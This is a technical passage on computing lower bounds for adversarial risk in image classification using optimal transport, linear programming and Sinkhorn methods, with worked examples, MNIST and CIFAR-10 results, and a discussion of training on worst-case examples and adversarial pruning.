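To compute a worst-case distribution for a finite data set, one first lists the interactions, the sets of differently labelled points that the adversary can bring to one location, and then solves the adversary's linear program over that list. Solving a linear program is routine, but the list can be enormous. With 10 classes of 100 images, there are about $10^{20}$ ways to pick at most one image from each class. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) makes the computation practical by listing only sets whose points the adversary can bring together and by leaving out large sets.

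### Listing the interactions

The list starts with the single points and every pair of differently labelled points at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If several points can all meet, any subset of them can too, so a triple needs testing only if all its pairs have passed. To find larger interactions, the algorithm takes two interactions of size $k-1$ that share $k-2$ points, checks that the two remaining points have different labels, and tests whether all $k$ points can meet. It starts with pairs and works up to a chosen size. For 1,000 images in 10 equal classes, there are 450,000 pairs to test, and if all of them passed, there would be 120 million triples to test.

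The test is easy when $d$ is the maximum-coordinate distance, which for images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The points within $\varepsilon$ of an image then form a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. Several boxes share a point exactly when, in every coordinate, the largest and smallest values among the images differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The midpoint of those two values in each coordinate gives one shared point. This condition can be checked one pair of images at a time, so three or more boxes share a point whenever every two of them do.

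In Euclidean distance, the sets are balls, and pairwise overlap is not enough, as the triangle showed. The balls share a point exactly when the smallest ball that encloses all the data points in question has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$, and its centre is then a meeting place. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, compute this radius from the distances between the points, which saves working with thousands of pixel coordinates. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, the sphere through all the points has radius

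$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\mathbf 1^{\top}D^{-1}\mathbf 1}},$$

provided $D$ is invertible. For the triangle with sides of length 1, $D$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so $\mathbf 1^\top D^{-1}\mathbf 1=3/2$ and $r=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, as before.

The sphere through all the points is the smallest enclosing one only if no entry of $D^{-1}\mathbf 1$ is negative. In an obtuse triangle, for example, the entry for the obtuse corner is negative, and the smallest ball has the longest side as its diameter. Dai and colleagues handle this by dropping the points with negative entries and taking the sphere through the rest. This works for three points but can fail for four. For the points $(-1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.3,0.26)$, it gives a radius of 1.25, while the smallest enclosing ball has radius 1. A general smallest-enclosing-ball routine avoids the problem.

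The computed risk is still a valid lower bound if the list lacks an interaction, since this only reduces the adversary's options, but it may be too high to be a lower bound if the list includes a set whose members cannot all meet. It is therefore unsafe in Euclidean distance to accept every set whose members are pairwise close, even though doing so is faster.

### Solving the linear program

The solver needs a matrix with one row per data point and one column per interaction, with a 1 wherever the point belongs to the interaction. Using the point weights $w_z$ and the interaction masses $m_S$ from the previous section, it looks for the smallest total $\sum_S m_S$ that uses up every point's weight exactly. By duality, this total is the best accuracy the learner can guarantee, so

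$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)=1-\sum_S m_S=\sum_S(|S|-1)\,m_S.$$

The second equality holds because the weights add up to 1 and an interaction with $|S|$ members uses $|S|\,m_S$ of that total. It shows that the errors come from the meeting places, where the learner classifies one label's mass correctly and misclassifies the rest.

In the triangle with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.6$, the seven entries in the list are three single points, three pairs and one triple. One optimal solution puts 0.25 on the triple, 0.10 on the pair of corners 1 and 2, and the last 0.05 on corner 1 alone. The total is 0.40, so the risk is 0.6.

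To turn a solution into a data set, one moves a fraction $m_S/w_z$ of the mass of each point $z$ in $S$ to the meeting place of $S$ and leaves the mass of single-point interactions where it is. The meeting places keep every pixel between the values it has in the original images, so they are valid images too. The linear program always has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than the program has rows, so a data set of 1,000 images has a worst-case distribution with at most 1,000 locations, however many interactions are listed. Simplex solvers return such a solution, but interior-point solvers tend to spread the mass over many more interactions unless they add a clean-up step.

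García Trillos and García Trillos point out that the learner's cross-entropy program is an instance of $\alpha$-fair packing, a problem about sharing limited resources for which algorithms already exist. The worst-case distribution again comes out of the solution. Let $\psi_z$ be the optimal guarantee for point $z$ and let $m_S$ now be the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint for interaction $S$, which most convex solvers report. The optimality conditions give

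$$w_z=\psi_z\sum_{S\ni z}m_S,$$

so the adversary can send mass $m_S\psi_z$ from each member $z$ to the meeting place of $S$ and use up every point exactly. At an occupied meeting place, the labels then occur in the proportions $\psi_z$, which are also the probabilities that the optimal classifier gives them there. In numerical experiments, García Trillos and García Trillos obtained tighter lower bounds on the cross-entropy risk from this program than from the 0-1 loss.

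### Truncation

Most calculations stop the list at a truncation level $L$, the largest number of points allowed in an interaction. With $L=2$, the adversary may use only single points and pairs, so all the classes still take part but at most two can meet in one place. Removing these options from the minimization problem cannot lower the total mass or raise the computed risk, so the computed risk is a lower bound on the unrestricted optimum. In the triangle at $\varepsilon=0.6$, truncating at pairs gives a risk of 0.5, while the true value is 0.6.

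Dai and colleagues interpret the truncated value as the exact solution of a different game, in which the learner receives the perturbed input and a list of $L$ labels that includes the true one. With $L=2$ in the triangle, the adversary can still move all three corners to the centre, but the learner can always use the list to rule out one label.

García Trillos and colleagues bound the error by breaking up the large interactions. Suppose an optimal solution of the full problem puts mass $m$ on an interaction of size $k>L$. One can replace it by all its subsets of size $L$. Each point belongs to $\binom{k-1}{L-1}$ of these, so each subset needs mass $m/\binom{k-1}{L-1}$ to use up the same weight. There are $\binom kL$ subsets, so their total mass is $\frac kL m$, an increase of $\left(\frac kL-1\right)m$. If $M_k$ is the total mass on interactions of size $k$ in the full solution and $R_L$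 is the truncated risk, then

$$0\le R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)-R_L\le\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)M_k.$$

For the triangle solution above, the right-hand side is $0.5\times0.25=0.125$, and the true error is 0.1. The other optimal solution from the previous section puts only 0.20 on the triple, which gives a bound of 0.1.

This bound explains why truncation often works, but the bound is hard to use because it requires the solution of the full problem. The truncated solution gives a more practical test. Solvers return dual variables along with the masses, and here these are the learner's guarantees $g_z$. If the guarantees also add up to at most 1 on every larger interaction, they satisfy all the constraints of the full problem and the truncated risk is exact. In the triangle, the pair solution has guarantees of 1/2 at every corner. These add up to 1.5 on the triple, so they fail the test,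 and the truncated risk is not exact. If every guarantee is 0 or 1, the pair constraints already ensure that no interaction contains two points with guarantee 1, so adding larger interactions cannot change the risk.

Dai and colleagues found roughly this pattern on real images. At small budgets, adding triples barely changed the distribution of guarantees in their MNIST solution. At larger budgets, many points in the pair solution had guarantees close to 1/2, but few of them belonged to three-way conflicts that the triples would tighten, so the risk still changed little.

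Truncation also caps the computed risk at $1-1/L$. An interaction of at most $L$ points uses at most $L$ times its own mass, so the total mass of the interactions is at least $1/L$. With pairs, the computed risk cannot exceed 0.5 even if the true risk is 0.9.

### Column generation

One can also start with a short list of interactions and add larger ones only where they matter. After solving the program for the short list, one looks for a missing interaction whose guarantees add up to more than 1, adds it and solves again. Finding such an interaction is the difficult step. Operations researchers call this method column generation, because each interaction is a column of the matrix. It suits this problem well because at most $N$ interactions need to have nonzero mass when there are $N$ data points.

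Friesecke, Schulz and Vögler (2021), in *Genetic column generation*, studied this approach for transport problems from quantum chemistry. They proved that finding the best new column for these problems is NP-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They therefore replaced the exact search with a genetic one, which randomly alters columns that already carry mass and keeps an altered column if the current dual variables show that it would improve the solution. On test problems with up to 30 marginals and 120 grid points, this always found the exact optimum.

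Penka adapted the method to adversarial risk in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024). The search does not have to list all the interactions, and it gives a valid lower bound whenever it is stopped. But because the search is random, failing to find more interactions does not prove that none are missing, so the result may be below the true optimum.

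### The Sinkhorn algorithm

García Trillos and colleagues also give a method that avoids linear programming. It adds an entropy term to the objective, which rewards spreading the mass over many interactions:

$$\min_{m\ge0}\ \sum_S m_S+\eta\sum_S m_S(\log m_S-1),$$

with the same requirement that every point's weight be used up. The parameter $\eta>0$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The smoothed problem has exactly one solution, and it has the form

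$$m_S=\exp\Big(\frac{\sum_{z\in S}g_z-1}{\eta}\Big)$$

for some set of numbers $g_z$, one per data point. The algorithm only has to find these numbers, and it starts with all of them at zero. At each step, it picks the class whose weights the current masses match worst and updates every point $z$ in it by

$$g_z\ \leftarrow\ g_z+\eta\log\frac{w_z}{\sum_{S\ni z}m_S}.$$

Two points of the same class never share an interaction, so this update corrects all the masses in the class at once. It usually introduces errors in the other classes, so the algorithm moves to the next class and repeats the update until the total mismatch is small.

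A final rounding step removes the remaining mismatch. It scales down the interactions of any point that sends out too much mass, then covers any shortfall by leaving some of the point's mass where it is. The result is a permitted attack, which can't be better for the adversary than the optimal one. One minus its total mass is therefore at most the true optimum, so Sinkhorn also gives a lower bound. García Trillos and colleagues say that skipping the rounding has almost no effect on the computed risk, but without it the lower bound is no longer strictly guaranteed. The total should also exclude the entropy term, which is negative and would raise the reported risk, possibly above the true value.

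The smoothed problem can be solved by hand in the two-point cat and dog example, where the true optimum is 0.5. With $\eta=0.1$, the solution leaves a little of the probability mass at each point unpaired and gives a risk of 0.495. With $\eta=0.5$, the risk is only about 0.30.

A small $\eta$ is therefore more accurate, but it slows the algorithm and produces very small numbers that are hard to compute with. With $\eta=0.01$, every $m_S$ starts at $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, which is below the normal range of single-precision arithmetic. García Trillos and colleagues report numerical instability when $\eta$ is below about 0.01 and typically set $\eta$ near that value, with a permitted mismatch of 0.001. On a synthetic data set with six classes of 100 points each, even $\eta=0.1$ gave a result close to the exact truncated risk.

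Their theorem calls for much smaller values. To get within $\delta$ of the truncated optimum with $K$ classes of $n$ points, it sets $\eta=\delta/(4L\log(Kn))$, which for $\delta=0.01$, $L=2$ and 1,000 points is about 0.0002. With that setting, the number of operations grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{L^2K^2\,|\mathcal I_L|\,\log(Kn)}{\delta^2},$$

where $|\mathcal I_L|$ is the number of interactions in the list and no point has much less weight than the others. In practice, people use settings outside the theorem's guarantee of accuracy, but with rounding the answer is a valid lower bound for any $\eta$. The length of the list still dominates the cost. In the worst case it grows like $n^L$ with truncation and like $n^K$ without.

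### The conflict hypergraph and its shortcuts

Dai and colleagues independently derived the same linear program from graph theory. Their conflict hypergraph has a vertex for each data point and a hyperedge (an edge that can join more than two vertices) for each interaction. The adversary covers the vertices using the smallest total hyperedge weight. It may cover a point more than the point's weight requires, but this does not change the optimum, because it can always remove the surplus point from an interaction and keep the others. If an optimal cover does cover a point more than necessary, every optimal classifier gives that point a guarantee of zero.

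With two classes, the hypergraph is a bipartite graph and the problem is the matching problem from the previous section, which special algorithms solve much faster than a general linear programming solver. Dai and colleagues use this to get a quick bound for ten classes by solving all 45 two-class problems, then finding the best way for the adversary to pair up the classes. This corresponds to an adversary who must choose the partner class before seeing the image, and so cannot pair one handwritten 4 with a 9 and another with a 7 according to their shapes. This bound took the least computation and could be computed for larger budgets than the others, but it was much looser than the bound from truncation.

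They also computed an upper limit on the unrestricted optimum. Larger interactions can add at most the difference between this limit and the truncated risk. The simplest version goes through the data points in random order and keeps each point that comes before all the points it conflicts with. It keeps a point with $d$ conflicts with probability $1/(d+1)$. No two of the kept points conflict, so some hard classifier gets all of them right under any attack, and the unrestricted optimum is at most one minus their expected weight. Dai and colleagues improve on this by favouring points with high guarantees in the pair solution.

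### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments by García Trillos and colleagues used 100 images from each of the 10 classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both Euclidean and maximum-coordinate distance. They compared linear programming with Sinkhorn at truncation levels 2 (pairs) and 3 (triples). When the risk was below about 0.3, the curves for pairs and triples were nearly identical. Sinkhorn always gave a somewhat lower risk than linear programming, as expected. It was also much faster at large budgets, where the linear program with triples became so slow that the researchers stopped it early. The plotted run times extend to roughly 4,000 seconds for MNIST and 8,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 with Euclidean distance, compared with about 200 and 1,500 seconds with maximum-coordinate distance.

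Agreement between pairs and triples does not prove that either is close to the full answer, so García Trillos and colleagues also tested smaller sets of 4 classes with 50 images each, where they could include interactions of all four classes. In almost all of these tests, pairs alone matched the full problem up to a risk of about 0.3. Above that, the results differed, especially in maximum-coordinate distance. This is probably because large interactions form more easily under that distance, since any set of pairwise-close images can be perturbed to a common point.

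These experiments use large budgets. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the maximum-coordinate budgets start at about 60 for CIFAR-10 and 120 for MNIST, while tests of robust CIFAR-10 networks commonly use 8. At a budget of 127.5, near the top of the MNIST range, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the true risk for ten equally sized classes is 0.9. Truncating to pairs gives a risk of at most 0.5, and truncating to triples gives at most about 0.67. García Trillos and colleagues argue that high risks matter little in practice, because a risk of 20% already suggests training with a smaller budget. That seems reasonable for choosing a budget, but someone who wants worst-case examples at a large budget cannot rely on pairs.

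Dai and colleagues handled larger samples by keeping the budgets smaller. They computed truncated bounds in Euclidean distance for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, with interactions of up to four points where possible. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=3$ (about 765 on the 0 to 255 scale, if their pixels run from 0 to 1 as usual), they found 3 million triples and 10 million interactions of size four, none of which changed the bound. At $\varepsilon=4$, these larger interactions outnumbered the pairs by about 100 to 1 and still made no noticeable difference. The upper limit was close to the truncated risk at small budgets but rose sharply from about $\varepsilon=3$ for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, so it cannot confirm that truncation is harmless beyond those budgets. They could solve three-class problems with 1,000 images per class exactly, and in these, triples began to matter only when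 the risk exceeded 0.4.

A larger budget can lead the adversary to use fewer large interactions. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with six equally weighted points, in which three points of different classes form a small central triangle and each has an outer partner about 2.02 away. For budgets between 0.58 and 1.01, the adversary merges the three central points and the risk is 1/3. Just above 1.01, it can instead pair each central point with its outer partner, which raises the risk to 1/2 and uses no triples. Worst-case examples for a small budget may therefore be a poor starting point for finding those for a larger one.

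### Signs of failure

The length of the list of interactions is usually the first obstacle. On three small data sets, García Trillos and colleagues found that the number of large interactions grew very quickly once the budget passed a sharp threshold. One can estimate the list's length before building it by drawing random pairs or triples from different classes, finding the share that can meet, and multiplying that share by the number of possible pairs or triples. If the list would not fit in memory, one can reduce the budget, lower the truncation level, use column generation or use fewer data points.

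The linear programming solver may also fail to converge. When this happened with Mosek, their main solver, Dai and colleagues switched to CVXOPT. With any solver, the total mass $\sum_S m_S$ and the learner's guaranteed accuracy $\sum_z w_z g_z$ should be equal at the end, by duality, and a visible gap means that the solver has stopped too soon. The rounding step from the Sinkhorn method turns any set of masses into a permitted attack, so even a solver that stops too soon provides a valid, if weaker, lower bound.

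For Sinkhorn, an $\eta$ that is too small causes overflow, zeros or a mismatch that stops shrinking. An $\eta$ that is too large is harder to notice, because the algorithm converges quickly to a risk that is too low. Comparing the results for a few values of $\eta$ with the linear program, at a budget where both are feasible, can reveal this. If the risk from the linear program falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, there is an error, because a larger budget never takes options away from the adversary.

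### How small the samples are

The full training sets have 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The experiments with 1,000 images use about 2% of the data, and the four-class check uses 200 images. A data set 50 times as large has 2,500 times as many possible pairs and 125,000 times as many possible triples. Dai and colleagues could handle the full sets only with truncation and at budgets small enough to keep the list manageable. They describe the exact ten-class problem as computationally infeasible.

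A small sample also tends to lower the optimal risk, because its images have fewer close neighbours from other classes and the adversary finds fewer partners for them. On average, the optimal risk of a random sample is at most that of the full data set. The best classifier for the full data has the same expected risk on a random sample as on the full data, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. By a similar argument, the average optimal risk cannot fall as the sample grows. Plotting the average optimal risk for random samples of, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 images gives a rough idea of whether the risk is still climbing.

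## Training a restricted model on the worst-case examples

The solvers in the previous section return a list of interactions, each with a mass $m_S$. Turning this list into training data for a network or any other restricted model takes little extra work, but it is harder to determine whether the resulting model will be robust.

### From interactions to training examples

For each interaction $S$ with positive mass, choose a location $b_S$ within $\varepsilon$ of all its members. Place one copy of that location in the training set for each label in $S$, and give every copy the weight $m_S$. Then fit the model by minimizing the weighted loss

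$$\sum_S m_S\sum_{z\in S}\ell\big(g(b_S),y_z\big),$$

where $y_z$ is the label of data point $z$. A single-point interaction contributes one copy, which normally stays at the original input. García Trillos and colleagues accept any location within reach of the whole interaction. Where there are several, their 2022 paper suggests taking the one closest to the average of the members, which at least makes the data set reproducible.

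The copies at one location differ only in their labels, so one example with a soft label can replace them. This example has weight $|S|\,m_S$, and its soft label gives each label in $S$ equal probability. The replacement leaves the total loss unchanged, for both 0-1 loss and cross-entropy, and keeps conflicting labels in the same training batch. If the masses come from the cross-entropy program, the soft label uses the proportions $\psi_z$ from that program's solution instead of equal probabilities.

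In the triangle with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.55$, the recipe gives six weighted copies at three locations:

| Location | Copies | Combined weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where balls 1 and 2 overlap | label 1 (0.25), label 2 (0.25) | 0.50 | 50% label 1, 50% label 2 |
| Where balls 1 and 3 overlap | label 1 (0.15), label 3 (0.15) | 0.30 | 50% label 1, 50% label 3 |
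| Where balls 2 and 3 overlap | label 2 (0.10), label 3 (0.10) | 0.20 | 50% label 2, 50% label 3 |

The training set contains none of the three original points. A model that minimizes cross-entropy on these examples should assign each label a probability of 50% at all three locations, which gives a loss of $\ln2$.

Training can still use random flips and crops. A flipped meeting place is still within $\varepsilon$ of the flipped originals, and cropping all the images in the same way cannot increase the distances between them. The examples therefore remain a permitted attack on the enlarged data set. They may no longer be a worst case for it, because flips and crops can bring new pairs of images close enough to share a meeting place.

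### The choice of location

At $\varepsilon=0.55$, balls 1 and 2 overlap in a lens about 0.10 wide and 0.46 tall, and we can place the copies anywhere in this lens. An unrestricted learner does equally well wherever we place them, because its lowest possible 0-1 loss on the examples always equals the unrestricted optimum.

Some locations may be harder for a restricted learner than others. Suppose there are two data points, one at $-1$ with label A and weight 0.6, and one at $+1$ with label B and weight 0.4, and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$. Let $\mathcal G$ contain the soft classifiers whose probability for B never falls from left to right and rises by at most 1/2 per unit of distance. The points are too far apart for perturbations within the budget to bring them to the same location, so both are single-point interactions, and the unrestricted optimum is 0.

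If the points stay at $-1$ and $+1$, the probability for B can rise from 0 to 1 between them, so the best member of $\mathcal G$ has a 0-1 loss of 0. If they move to $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, the probability can rise by only 1/2. The best member then assigns B a probability of 0 at $-0.5$ and 1/2 at $+0.5$, with a loss of $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. Both data sets are worst-case distributions for an unrestricted learner, but only the second shows this family's limitation.

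### A chain of bounds

The fixed-attack risk of a family is the lowest risk that it can reach on one perturbed data set that is held fixed. Let $\tilde\mu^*$ be an exact worst-case distribution and let $\hat g$ be any trained member of $\mathcal G$. Then

$$\underbrace{R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)}_{\text{unrestricted optimum}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}R(g,\tilde\mu^*)}_{\text{fixed-attack risk}}\ \le\ \underbrace{R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)}_{\text{restricted optimum}}\ \le\ \underbrace{R_\varepsilon(\hat g)}_{\text{risk of trained model}}.$$

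The left inequality holds because, by the saddle-point property, no classifier has an expected loss below $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)$ on $\tilde\mu^*$, so no member of $\mathcal G$ does either. The middle inequality holds because $\tilde\mu^*$ is one of the adversary's possible attacks, so the loss of each $g \in \mathcal G$ on it is at most the adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(g)$, and minimizing both sides over $\mathcal G$ preserves the inequality. The last inequality holds because $\hat g$ belongs to $\mathcal G$.

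The middle step relies on the equivalence between moving points and moving distributions. This equivalence holds for each classifier separately on finite data, so it holds for any family. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves it for restricted families on general distributions when the loss is continuously differentiable.

In the example with limited slopes, leaving the points where they are gives the four values 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The classifier that fits the unmoved points perfectly gives B a probability of 0.25 at $-0.5$ and 0.75 at $+0.5$, so its adversarial risk is $0.6\times0.25+0.4\times0.25=0.25$. Moving the points to $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ gives the values 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the fitted model is the best in the family.

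The fixed-attack risk is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the restricted optimum only if it is a global minimum. This is a serious limitation for networks, because training yields the loss of one model on the fixed examples, which may be well above the lowest loss in the family. Suppose $\mathcal G$ contains the hard classifiers that answer A to the left of a threshold and B to the right of it. If training gets stuck at a threshold of 1.5, the loss on the two unmoved points is 0.4. But a threshold at 0 has an adversarial risk of 0, so 0.4 is not a lower bound for the family. When the fitting problem is convex, as it is for cross-entropy with a model that is linear in its parameters, a solver can certify a lower bound by duality, but there is no practical way to do this for most networks.

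The loss of $\hat g$ on the fixed examples is at least the unrestricted optimum and at most the model's own adversarial risk. If the average 0-1 loss on an exact solution falls below the unrestricted optimum, there must be a mistake, such as unweighted copies or a meeting place outside one of the balls.

An approximate solution obtained by truncation, or by Sinkhorn followed by rounding, is still a permitted attack, so its fixed-attack risk is still a lower bound on the restricted optimum. But this bound may be below the unrestricted optimum, because the attack may not be a worst case. The same can happen if one solves the 0-1 problem and then trains with cross-entropy.

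### Why a good fit need not be robust

By the saddle-point property, the robust classifier is one of the best fits to the worst-case distribution, but other best fits may not be robust.

In the same two-point example, A is at $-1$ with weight 0.6, B is at $+1$ with weight 0.4, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of left-to-right thresholds. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the adversary cannot bring the points together, so the clean data are already a worst-case distribution. A threshold at 0.9 fits them perfectly, but the adversary can then move B from 1 to 0.5, where the classifier predicts A, so the adversarial risk is 0.4. A threshold at 0 would have an adversarial risk of 0, but it fits the training data no better than the threshold at 0.9.

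The same training method can work with a larger budget. At $\varepsilon=1$ the adversary can move both points to 0. If it does, the training set is a single location with 60% A and 40% B, and the best fit under the 0-1 loss is to answer A at 0. Every left-to-right threshold that does so also answers A everywhere to the left of 0, which covers everywhere the adversary can move the A point. The threshold is therefore always right about A but can be wrong about B, so its adversarial risk is 0.4, the unrestricted optimum.

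An unrestricted learner could fit this training set equally well and end up with the worst possible classifier. For instance, it could answer A at 0 and to the right, and B to the left. Its loss at 0 is 0.4, the lowest possible. But it misclassifies both original points, so its adversarial risk is 1 even if the adversary moves nothing. Restricting the family can therefore help if the restriction happens to suit the data.

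The result also depends on where the solver puts unpaired mass. At $\varepsilon=1$ a solver will pair 0.4 of A with the 0.4 of B at location 0, and may leave the remaining 0.2 of A at $-1$. The two labels are then tied at 0. A left-to-right threshold at $-0.5$ classifies the leftover A correctly and predicts B at 0, for a loss of 0.4, the same as before. Its adversarial risk is 0.6, because the adversary can move all of A to 0. Both versions of the data are exact worst-case distributions, but only one is safe for training this family.

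In the triangle, the 0-1 loss allows even more bad fits. A classifier could output "1" where balls 1 and 2 overlap, "2" where balls 2 and 3 overlap and "3" where balls 1 and 3 overlap. It classifies half of the mass correctly, which is the best possible. But its adversarial risk is 1, because each corner can move to an overlap where the classifier outputs the other ball's label. Training with cross-entropy on the 50/50 soft labels rules this classifier out, because any departure from 50/50 at the three locations raises the loss. This training still doesn't constrain the classifier's predictions in the rest of each ball.

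This gap is likely to matter most for images at the perturbation budgets people normally use. If each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, two CIFAR-10 images can be perturbed into the same image only if none of their pixel values differ by more than 16. Probably very few pairs of images from different classes are that similar. If so, the recipe would return almost exactly the clean training set, and training on it would be nearly the same as ordinary training, which produces networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

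### Ways to improve the training data

One option is to keep the masses fixed and, during training, move each $b_S$ within the overlap of its balls to wherever the current model has the highest total loss on the stack. In maximum-coordinate distance the overlap is a box, so this is PGD with a slightly different box constraint, and for single points it is exactly PGD. For an equally weighted stack of A and B, the cross-entropy is lowest where the model gives each label 50% and rises as the model favors either label, so the search looks for places where the model is too confident about an input that could be either.

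In the threshold example at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the hardest locations for the two labels are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and every left-to-right threshold that separates them has zero adversarial risk. Using the location closest to the average, as suggested, would not have found these locations, because the average of a single point is the point itself.

Moving the worst-case examples to harder locations does not always expose the full adversarial risk, because the masses stay fixed. The earlier classifier, which answers B to the left of 0 and A elsewhere, is an example at $\varepsilon=1$. The stack of A and B can only be at 0, where the classifier gets half of it right. The leftover 0.2 of A can move to the left of 0, where it is misclassified. The total loss is 0.6, but the adversarial risk is 1. To expose the remaining 0.4, the adversary would have to move the stacked A and B examples separately.

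Mixing in ordinary PGD examples deals with this. One can minimize

$$(1-\beta)\,R(g,\tilde\mu^*)+\beta\,R_{\mathrm{PGD}}(g),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{PGD}}(g)$ is the loss on PGD examples computed for the current model and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Both terms are at most $R_\varepsilon(g)$, so the global minimum of the mixture is still a lower bound on the restricted optimum. With $\beta=0.5$ and an attack that finds the worst points, the threshold at 0.9 now has a loss of 0.2 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, while the threshold at 0 still has a loss of 0.

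It's less clear what the transport examples would add to PGD. PGD examples alone would be enough if the attack always found the worst points and training always found the global minimum, but in practice neither is true. PGD attacks each input separately, whereas the transport solution identifies groups of inputs that no classifier can get all right. Showing the network 50/50 labels for these groups might make training steadier, but this is a guess, and it only applies at budgets where such groups exist.

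A third approach is to keep a collection of attacks, fit the model to minimize its largest loss on any of them, attack the fitted model, add the new attack to the collection, and repeat. In the threshold example at $\varepsilon=0.5$, this takes at most three fits. If the threshold is too far right, the attack moves B to 0.5, and later fits must put the threshold at 0.5 or below. If it is then too far left, the attack moves A to $-0.5$, and the next fit must put the threshold between these two points. Each fit, if solved exactly, gives a lower bound on the restricted optimum, and each attack that finds the true worst points gives an upper bound.

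Pooling the attacks into one data set is easier and also gives a valid lower bound, as long as each original point's weight is divided among its copies. Adding copies at full weight would change the class frequencies, so the pooled data would no longer be a permitted attack on the original distribution.

Training could also use the learner's guarantees, which the solver returns along with the masses. If a trained model falls short of these guarantees by at most $\delta$, its adversarial 0-1 risk is at most $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)+\delta$. Training could penalize the model only where an attack pushes the probability below the guarantee, which avoids using capacity on points that even the best classifier gives up. However, a restricted family may need to give up other points. In the earlier example with A, B and A on a line and $\varepsilon=0.25$, all the guarantees are 1, and a single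 cut cannot meet them all.

### Dohmatob's case for augmented data

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, argues for training on precomputed attacks more strongly than García Trillos and colleagues do. For two equally frequent classes, he shows that a lower bound on adversarial error has the same form as the formula for ordinary error, with perturbed classes replacing the original ones. He concludes that practitioners should train normally on adversarially augmented data instead of training adversarially on normal data.

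The two-point examples show that this is not reliable as general advice. Normal training on the right perturbed data has the same lowest achievable error as robust training on the original data, but the classifiers that reach this minimum can differ between the two. The threshold at 0.9 is a perfect result of normal training at $\varepsilon=0.5$, yet it has an adversarial risk of 0.4.

The advice works much better when the perturbed classes have no gaps between them. For the two Gaussians from earlier, with means at $-1$ and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst-case attack moves the means to $-0.5$ and 0.5. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the best classifier on the perturbed data is determined almost everywhere. It is a threshold at 0, which is also the optimal robust classifier. A learner with unlimited perturbed data and a family that contains this threshold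 would find it by normal training.

A finite sample always has gaps, and in high dimensions they are large. Dohmatob himself notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the optimal attack generally grows exponentially with the dimension. So even where the argument holds for the full distribution, an attack computed from a few thousand images may be a poor substitute for the optimal one.

His theorem moves each class by at most $\varepsilon/2$, although his definition of adversarial error lets the attacker move an input by up to $\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore valid but weaker than it could be. For the two Gaussians at $\varepsilon=0.5$, it gives an error of about 0.23, while the true optimum is about 0.31. Anyone who generates training data this way should use the full budget of $\varepsilon$.

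### Adversarial pruning

The closest thing to an experimental test comes from adversarial pruning, which removes training data instead of perturbing it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) propose the method in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* for classifiers that make local predictions, such as nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. Given a radius $r$, it deletes as few training points as possible so that all remaining points with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, then trains the classifier on the remaining points.

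With two classes, this is the same matching problem as for cats and dogs, so the share of points deleted by pruning equals the unrestricted optimum for the training set at $\varepsilon=r$. Pruning keeps the points with guarantee 1 and deletes those with guarantee 0. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set to delete is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. Yang and colleagues note that the classifier's robustness only requires the remaining classes to be separated, so deleting more points than necessary lowers accuracy but not robustness.

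Pruning suits a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. If a remaining training point moves by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from where it started and more than $r$ from every point with another label, so the classifier still gives it the same label. The nearest-neighbour classifier also handles the two-point example at $\varepsilon=0.5$ correctly, because its boundary is at 0. Pruning would not have helped the threshold classifier, because there is nothing to delete.

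Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine two-class data sets with four classifiers: nearest neighbours with one and with three neighbours, decision trees and random forests. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, used maximum-coordinate distance and set $r=0.3$. The image data were pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), and they first reduced each image to 25 numbers. They then measured the average distance an attack had to move a correctly classified test input to change the prediction, using 100 such inputs. The score is this distance for the defended classifier divided by the distance for the undefended one, so a score above 1 is an improvement.

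Pruning scored above 1, meaning it made the classifier more robust than no defence, in all 36 combinations of data set and classifier, with values from 1.04 to 4.69. A simple form of adversarial training attacks each training point once, adds the results to the training set and retrains. It scored below 1 in 22 of the 36 combinations, so it usually made the classifier less robust. On trees and forests, pruning also beat robust splitting, a defence designed for them, in 13 of 18 cases.

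For 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, the attack finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so a weak attack cannot explain their scores. For the other two classifiers, the attack is approximate. The score excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, so it does not measure how much pruning reduces accuracy.

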